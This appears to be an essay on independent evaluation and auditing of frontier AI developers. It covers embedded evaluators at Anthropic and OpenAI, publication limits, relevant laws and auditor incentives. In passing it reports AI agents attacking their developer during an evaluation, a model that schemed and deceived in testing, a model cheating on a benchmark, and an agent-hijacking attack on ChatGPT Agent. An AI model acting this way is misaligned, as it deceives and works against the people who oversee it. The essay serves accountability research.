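The Hugging Face break-in also led Anthropic and OpenAI to promise outsiders much more. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

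OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. Later that month, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions the companies should meet, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported.

Both companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI as promising "editorial independence". In private, both companies sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and banning evaluators from being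 embedded at two companies at once.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work, because evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, only to remove secret details, and that evaluators could disclose large cuts.

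The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can sincerely want independent conclusions and still insist on removing trade secrets. But another of Reuters' sources pointed out that the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. For example, to explain that a model was hard to monitor because it was a looped transformer, an evaluator would have to reveal its architecture, which most developers keep secret.

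The companies' fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. Evaluators who hold more secrets will be more attractive targets. That is a good reason for them to work on the developer's machines, but a weaker reason to let the developer edit their conclusions.

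### The terms at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

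Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six members of the METR team have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

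These terms come close to what Amodei promised, at least for METR. Important evidence about risk could still fall under the architecture category and be left out, but readers would know that something was missing. Accenture may have less freedom if Anthropic treats it as a new firm whose reports need approval.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that this kind of access can show where a public report is imprecise. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and that Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less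 than two".

Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence, and outsiders indeed can't check the calculation. But METR's review corrected a misleading impression that Anthropic's technically accurate statement had created. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also links the review to new calls for regulation of AI systems that build their successors.

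The main weakness is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges argues that comparing METR to a bank supervisor is misleading because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Ending METR's access would look bad for Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but mostly while the public is paying attention.

### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms.

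| Evaluator and host | Duration and staff | What the evaluators can examine | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; redactions in categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training checkpoints and data, test results, monitoring records | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
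| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests and past transcripts | Can request redactions of non-public information; no published results about internal-only models |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

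None of this gives outsiders the access that employees have. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees help evaluators discover what they have overlooked.

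Even Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other OpenAI employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Before publishing something an employee said, Apollo must either establish it independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. These rules protect OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but they also prevent employees from raising concerns with Apollo in confidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

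The ban on publishing about internal-only models may be the most serious restriction. Developers can use their strongest models internally long before releasing them, and might never release a dangerous one. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but its public report can describe only released ones. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least press the company to act.

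OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce expects a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but considers it a retreat from Altman's pledge. That seems right, but the programme is a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts because the assessors can now tell the public about many of the limits on their work. Transluce will list which access requests OpenAI declined.

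### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who feel able to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 joint paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

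OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

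The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator, and a company can use such a rule to punish an inconvenient employee. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell METR. OpenAI's list of approved employees may reassure those on it that the company permits the conversation, but it doesn't help an employee who has seen something worrying and is not on the list.

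### Powers that do not depend on consent

The European Union has the strongest legal power to inspect a model without the developer's agreement. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

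Since August 2026, Article 101 has allowed the Commission to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million, which few developers could treat as an ordinary business expense.

Article 92 satisfies premise 3 better than any voluntary programme, but only for the Commission and the experts it appoints. The article gives academics and nonprofits no right of access. The Act applies to models that developers place on the EU market, so the Commission may struggle to use it to inspect a model that an American company keeps for internal use.

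American state laws mostly require developers to disclose information, without letting anyone inspect their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They must also state how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

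According to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI had no duty under California's SB 53 to report the Hugging Face break-in, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents attacked the company during an evaluation. California law therefore gave outsiders no right to the information that METR obtained by invitation.

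New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, about the price of one audit at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels. A fine alone would hardly deter a large developer, but bad publicity and the prospect of repeated violations might.

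Illinois will require audits that California leaves optional. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026 and effective from the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. This requirement is weaker than the Commission's power to demand access, unless auditors can also insist on seeing the relevant models and records.

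Some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier developers nationwide, as Goyal and colleagues note, but these were still proposals in late November 2026.

### Voluntary federal commitments

For now, the US federal government relies mainly on agreements with developers. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will choose their auditors before the minimum standards for their internal controls are settled, because those standards are due a month after the hiring deadline.

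The Accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but no fine. It may still change behaviour faster than the laws do. Illinois won't require an audit until 2028, while the Accord's deadline for hiring auditors is four weeks after the announcement. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The omission suggests that a modest official standard can give a company an excuse to do less than it promised.

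A separate voluntary framework governs the federal government's own testing. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the framework, which follows from a June 2026 executive order, should set rules for government access up to 30 days before a model's release. The White House planned to share it only with participating companies, and the order makes the process for benchmarking cyber capabilities classified. There are good reasons to keep hacking tests secret, but if the access rules are secret too, nobody outside the process can tell whether the government received enough access to find a serious fault. Organisations on the left and right have asked the administration to publish the framework.

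### Testing without an invitation

Most academics and independent testers will never work inside OpenAI or Anthropic, so they have to test closed models through the public interface. The terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards or reverse-engineering the model. Someone looking for jailbreaks may have to break those terms and risk a lawsuit and a closed account.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two commitments that would reduce this risk. Developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and not to suspend their accounts for testing. Since a criminal could claim to be a researcher, universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, and researchers who lost their accounts could appeal. The proposal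 also addresses a weakness of invitation-only programmes, which let companies favour evaluators they expect to be friendly.

A voluntary safe harbour would still depend on the company's consent, because the company could change its terms. Existing law protects outside researchers only partly. In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing an account, and testing a chatbot for flattery or political bias may not count as security research. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outside testers.

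A law could protect independent testers more reliably by barring companies from suing or suspending them for responsible testing. It would make black-box testing safer for testers and reduce developers' power to choose their critics. But it wouldn't have helped anyone investigate the Hugging Face break-in, because the evidence was in OpenAI's private records. It also wouldn't require developers to let testers write part of a model's reply or remove the chat format, the simple additions to black-box access that helped the AuditBench agent most.

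## Accountability when outsiders do the checking

An evaluator with full access and complete freedom to publish might still reach the wrong verdict, and a developer might ignore a correct one. If the model then harms someone, it matters who was supposed to prevent it. Some people say outsiders should check the developer's work, and others say the developer should take responsibility for its own product.

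### Two arguments about accountability

The case for outside checks builds on premise 4, that an outsider has less reason to overlook faults.

10. A developer gains from a favourable verdict on its own model.
11. Other people can't see most of the evidence behind that verdict, so they can't tell whether it is honest or biased.
12. Someone who gains nothing from the verdict can give them better grounds for trust.
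13. Therefore the developer's own verdict can't settle other people's doubts, and someone else should check.

The case for developer responsibility starts from who is able to act.

14. Whoever can reduce a risk most directly should answer for it.
15. The developer can retrain, restrict, delay or withdraw a model, and an inspector usually can't.
16. Inspection makes nobody safer until someone acts on it.
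17. A passed audit may let the developer share the blame for harm, or escape it.
18. Therefore the developer should remain fully responsible, whatever an inspector concluded.

Premise 10 is hard to dispute. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that the companies that build and sell AI also do much to design and promote tests of it. These tests serve as marketing, governance tools and evidence for or against regulation. A developer may well report its results honestly, but its critics would struggle to tell if it didn't, because it would report much the same verdict either way. A company can also honestly pass every test it picked while leaving out the most worrying risk. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute counts the freedom to choose which risks to examine among the benefits of independence. Some developers accept the general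 argument. Altman said in November that outside opinions on safety work would become increasingly important, NPR reported.

A White House official placed responsibility on developers, telling Axios that companies that find the situation so dire have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, also gives developers the main job. In its account, developers' internal teams assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders can confirm or add to that work.

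These positions are compatible as stated, since an outsider can judge a model while its developer answers for any harm. But they conflict if premise 17 is true, because outside checks would then weaken the developer's responsibility.

In the earlier invented example of a $100 billion accident, a fully liable developer would spend $0.4 billion on a safer training method because it expected to save $1 billion. Suppose a court treated a passed audit as a partial defence and moved 70% of the damages to the auditor. The developer would then expect to save only 0.3 × $1 billion = $0.3 billion, which is less than the method costs, so it would no longer use it. The auditor couldn't pay its $70 billion share, so the victims wouldn't be fully compensated. A legislature could avoid this by making auditors liable for their own negligence without reducing what the developer owes.

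Companies in other industries have pointed to their certificates after a disaster. In January 2019, a mining-waste dam at Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed and killed 270 people, a few months after the German certification company TÜV SÜD had declared it stable. The dam's owner, Vale, cited those declarations. Prosecutors charged people from both companies with homicide, so Vale shared the blame with TÜV SÜD but did not escape it.

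### A pollution experiment in Gujarat

Premise 12 requires an auditor who gains nothing from the verdict, which rules out one chosen and paid by its client. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, India, where factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Under the usual rules, each factory hired its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator over two years. They took 473 plants, chose about half of them at random for the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. For the chosen plants they made these changes:

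- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a thorough audit.
- Independent engineers went back and repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often reported readings just under the limit. Under the new rules, they were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. Some firms audited plants in both groups, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

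The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from a regulator that could shut them down.

A simple model helps to explain the change in reporting. An auditor who cares only about money will report a fault honestly if

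*q* × *D* > *p* × *V*.

Here *V* is the profit the auditor expects from the client's future business, *p* is how much an honest but unfavorable report raises the chance of losing that business, *q* is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *D* is what exposure would cost the auditor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future business is worth $5 million and an unfavorable report makes losing it 40 percentage points more likely. Honesty then costs the auditor $2 million on average. If exposure would cost $10 million but has only a 10% chance of happening, lying costs $1 million on average, so the auditor lies.

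Random assignment and central payment in Gujarat brought *p* close to zero, and the repeat measurements raised *q*. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. It does show that auditors can become much more honest when their incentives change, and that the companies they audit may then change their behaviour too.

The evidence from Gujarat applies only partly to AI. An engineer can repeat a measurement of chimney smoke and compare it with a legal limit, whereas AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure. A regulator could also punish the Gujarat plants, and an honest audit of an AI model would do less if nobody could punish the developer.

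### How AI developers choose and pay evaluators

Most AI evaluators work under rules closer to Gujarat's old ones. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes them as professionals who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, either directly or partly through free use of its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to please it. But assessors could still worry about whether OpenAI will hire them again, and that kind of worry may have been enough to influence auditors in Gujarat.

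METR has said that it takes no money from frontier developers, according to Curi. Refusing fees makes an evaluator less dependent on developers, but not fully independent. METR can still lose access, and *V* in the model above includes anything of value that an evaluator could lose. One expert quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He traced short testing windows and limited API access to the same problem.

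Companies have a reason to choose demanding evaluators, since approval from one known to be lenient is worth little. Mowshowitz, who criticises the terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments, still regards the four organisations it chose as good picks. But this incentive works only when readers can judge the evaluator. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, some by developers and some by outsiders. Only three gave details of how the evaluator was selected, its conflicts of interest or its contract. The review covered what the reports disclosed and did not judge the quality of the testing, so the other 17 evaluations may have been sound, but readers had little way to know.

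Personal ties are harder to deal with than fees. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for links to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing AI risk.

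These allegations suggest opposite biases. Someone with friends at OpenAI might judge it too leniently, while someone who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe might be too ready to find danger. Neither kind of tie shows that METR's findings are wrong. The usual defence is that AI safety has always been a small field and that developers' former staff know best how to test these models. That is a fair reason to hire them, but it doesn't establish how far readers should trust a particular report.

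Government evaluators avoid the commercial conflict but can face political pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials at the Commerce Department's evaluation centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It says the White House connection has raised concerns about the centre's independence.

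| Evaluator | Who pays | Who decides that it gets the work | What might bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old rules | The plant | The plant | Fear of losing the client |
| Gujarat auditors, new rules | A central fund | A random draw | Much less, because repeat measurements could expose a false reading |
| OpenAI's paid assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI | Fear of losing work and access |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Fear of losing work and access |
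| METR | Funders other than frontier developers | The developer that invites it | Fear of losing access; personal ties |
| CAISSI | The US government | The developer, for unreleased models | Political pressure |

No experiment like the one in Gujarat has compared AI evaluators under different rules, so the size of any bias is unknown. METR's work counts against the most cynical view. It published its concerns about OpenAI's right to block conclusions, and later corrected the impression Anthropic had given about its own research speed. Gujarat's auditors rarely did anything similar under the old rules.

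### Making evaluators more independent

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

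Disclosure is the easiest of these to adopt, and *Audit Cards* suggests that it would be a real change. By itself, it wouldn't alter anyone's incentives. Cooling-off periods would, but they could leave auditors without current expertise. AI is a young field and changes quickly, so an engineer who had to wait a year before joining an auditor would arrive with outdated knowledge of training methods.

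A narrower 2025 bill in the California Assembly proposed barring enrolled AI auditors from auditing companies in which they had other financial interests. The rule could stop auditors from owning shares in their clients, but it wouldn't do much about their hope of being rehired. The CBS News report *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes laws the state has since adopted to set standards for independent AI audits.

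Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such oversight resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat. It would raise *q*, the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *D*, what the auditor loses if that happens. Under American accounting rules, though, the company still pays its auditor, so such a body could leave *p* and *V* largely unchanged.

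A central fund would go further. Developers could pay a levy into it, and an independent body could draw an evaluator at random from an accredited list. The main difficulty is that few organisations can do the work. A random draw might send biologists to assess a hacking risk, so the body would have to draw separately within each specialism. Changing evaluators would also expose each developer's secrets to more of them, including some who had worked for its rivals. Trade secrets were already a large part of the dispute over publication rights that Stan covered in October, and developers would probably resist a system that made the problem worse.

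*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a proposal on an online forum, suggests a compromise. Evaluators would be nonprofits funded by companies, governments and donors, and no evaluator would depend on a single funder. A company would submit a near-final model at least a week before release, and the evaluator would commit in advance to publishing the results at launch. Committing early is a good idea because neither side knows yet whether the results will be embarrassing. But a week is much less than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues considered the minimum, and mixed funding doesn't help if the company can refuse to submit its next model.

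### Access without agreed standards of evidence

An honest evaluator with good access can still produce a verdict that nobody knows how to interpret. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses this problem in response to the companies' promises to give evaluators access, and discusses how to make sure the results are useful.

The result of METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on whether METR counted cheating as failure or success. More access wouldn't have settled that choice. Evaluators need a rule for scoring cheating that is agreed before the test. Otherwise, people could suspect them of picking the answer they wanted.

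Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a broader objection. Cotra worked on METR's Hugging Face report, so her doubts don't come from hostility to outside evaluators. She thinks it's premature to talk so much about auditors "verifying" safety, for these reasons:

- AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute.
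- No company has made a set of public claims that covers all the important questions.
- Researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful models would try to undermine human control, and good scores may only mean that training taught a model to do well on the benchmark.

She concludes that outsiders should mostly produce new evidence. Like scientists, they would form hypotheses about a risk and look for inventive ways to test them. They would also publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but wouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

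Publishing evaluators' evidence and methods would also help with independence, because other scientists could redo the analysis and more easily spot when a company has chosen a lenient evaluator. An overall verdict alone doesn't let outsiders distinguish a thorough investigation from a superficial one. Cotra adds that publication could let rival developers learn from one another's safety work, which legal and social obstacles make difficult to share privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could also help set standards.

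Cotra's own example shows how hard this is. The Hugging Face report has an appendix on its methods but doesn't include the investigators' prompts or code, and OpenAI limited how much raw reasoning they could quote. Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as she can.

Her argument is strongest for broad claims, such as that a model is safe to release. Outsiders can already check narrower ones. For example, METR could check Anthropic's claim about how much AI had sped up its research because the claim contained a number. An auditor can also check whether a company ran the tests it promised. These checks can reveal that a company's account of its own work is misleading, but they don't establish that a model is safe.

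Standards are starting to appear. OpenAI has proposed rules for matching a claim to its evidence. An evaluator who claims to have measured the most a model can do should give it the best tools and as much effort as a capable user reasonably would, and report why that setup is credible. One who compares two models under the same conditions should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. This advice is sensible, but OpenAI is helping to write the rules by which others will judge it, which is the situation that worries Abdu and Jacobs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, has also published best practice for outside evaluators, but neither document specifies how much risk is acceptable.

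Developers' own safety frameworks often don't specify what a company must do about an evaluator's findings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. If a framework has no threshold, an evaluator can report an alarming result and the company can reply that it doesn't have to act.

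### Whether developers act on findings

According to Premise 16, inspection makes nobody safer until someone acts on the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, provides the most systematic evidence on how often that happens. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected evaluation reports on leading models from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports date from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers then looked for public evidence that a company or a government had responded to each worrying finding.

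| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings, from 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 (14%) |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 (86%) |

The researchers counted a finding as adverse if it might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. This was reasonable, because a company can't easily complain that they judged it by someone else's standard. But the frameworks can be vague, so a good deal depends on the judgement of whoever codes the findings.

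A company's response counted only if the company took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the step publicly and say explicitly that it was responding to the finding. Real repairs therefore didn't count if the company never mentioned them or didn't link them to the outside report.

The study therefore measures attributed public responses, and the number of repairs could be much higher. If *r* is the share of findings that led to a repair and *d* is the share of those repairs that companies publicly credited to the finding, the study observes

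*r* × *d* = 14%.

If companies credited half of their repairs, they made repairs in response to 28% of the findings. If they credited a quarter, the figure is 56%. They would have had to credit only about one repair in seven for every finding to have led to one. (This assumes that the credit they gave was accurate.)

Companies have some good reasons to keep quiet about repairs. Announcing that they have blocked a jailbreak may encourage attackers to look for a variation. Lawyers may worry that announcing a repair looks like an admission of fault. An evaluator who tests a model before release may also report a flaw privately, and the developer may fix it without either of them publishing anything. The study would then miss both the finding and the repair.

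Some omissions could bias the study in the opposite direction. It would also miss any finding that a developer blocked an evaluator from publishing and then ignored. And a public response may not be effective, because a company can announce a new safeguard that doesn't work.

Casper also led the paper that called black-box access insufficient for rigorous audits and co-wrote the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, so he may be inclined to expect weak responses from companies. The researchers set their criteria for significant risk in advance, which gave them less room to bias the results.

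The 86% is best read as a measure of accountability, because it counts the serious findings for which the public couldn't tell whether developers had ignored them. Developers may have acted on some of them. This is a serious problem for the argument for outside checking, which is supposed to give people better grounds for trust than the developer's word. Even if an outsider establishes the fault independently, people still have to trust the developer about the repair.

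### Findings that led to a change

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, a September 2025 post by OpenAI, describes the clearest documented success. Testers at CAISI, as the American centre was then called, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. At first OpenAI's engineers thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with an agent-hijacking attack and succeeded about half the time. A real attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

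This case has everything the Belfer researchers looked for: a specific fault, a specific repair and public credit to the people who found it. But it was unusually easy, because flaws of this kind are close to ordinary software bugs, which engineers can often patch quickly without retraining the model. OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to act, since its customers would have been the victims. A tendency to deceive that a model learned in training would be much harder to remove.

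Claude Opus 4 is closer to that harder kind of case. Anthropic's May 2025 system card reports that Apollo Research tested an early version of the model, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic later released a version that it considered much better. But Anthropic attributed much of what Apollo saw to a weakness it had also found itself, so it might have made the same fix without Apollo. The early version obeyed harmful instructions too readily, and Anthropic had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent this. Apollo didn't test the final version, so the public had only Anthropic's less thorough tests as evidence that the problem was gone.

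Outside advice can also change how a developer tests its models. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to see what a criminal might achieve. Outside assessors reviewed the method over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the method in response, though not the models. It published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers could see how it had handled the advice.

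### Governments and other industries

The Belfer researchers also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but that only one case involved binding action. This weakens the reply that outside findings matter because they can reach governments. They reach governments fairly often, but governments have almost never used them to make a company do something. The laws that would let them do so are mostly new, so binding action might become more common. The researchers also didn't count customers who quietly chose another model.

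In Gujarat, a regulator's backing allowed auditors to influence plants. The study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Most current arrangements deal only with access. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, nobody outside OpenAI checked whether its fixes worked.

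Outside bodies don't always need the power to order changes. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it can't force anyone to follow them. By law, the Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to it, saying whether it will adopt the recommendation and, if not, why. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily for gpt-oss.

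A comparable duty on AI developers would be a small burden, and could allow them to send details of security flaws to a regulator in confidence. It would leave the decision about a repair with the developer, as premise 15 suggests it should. It would also make it harder for the developer to use a passed audit as a defence, because there would be a written record of every fault it knew about and chose not to fix. The duty wouldn't be enough on its own if a developer falsely claimed in writing to have fixed a fault, so someone would have to retest the model.
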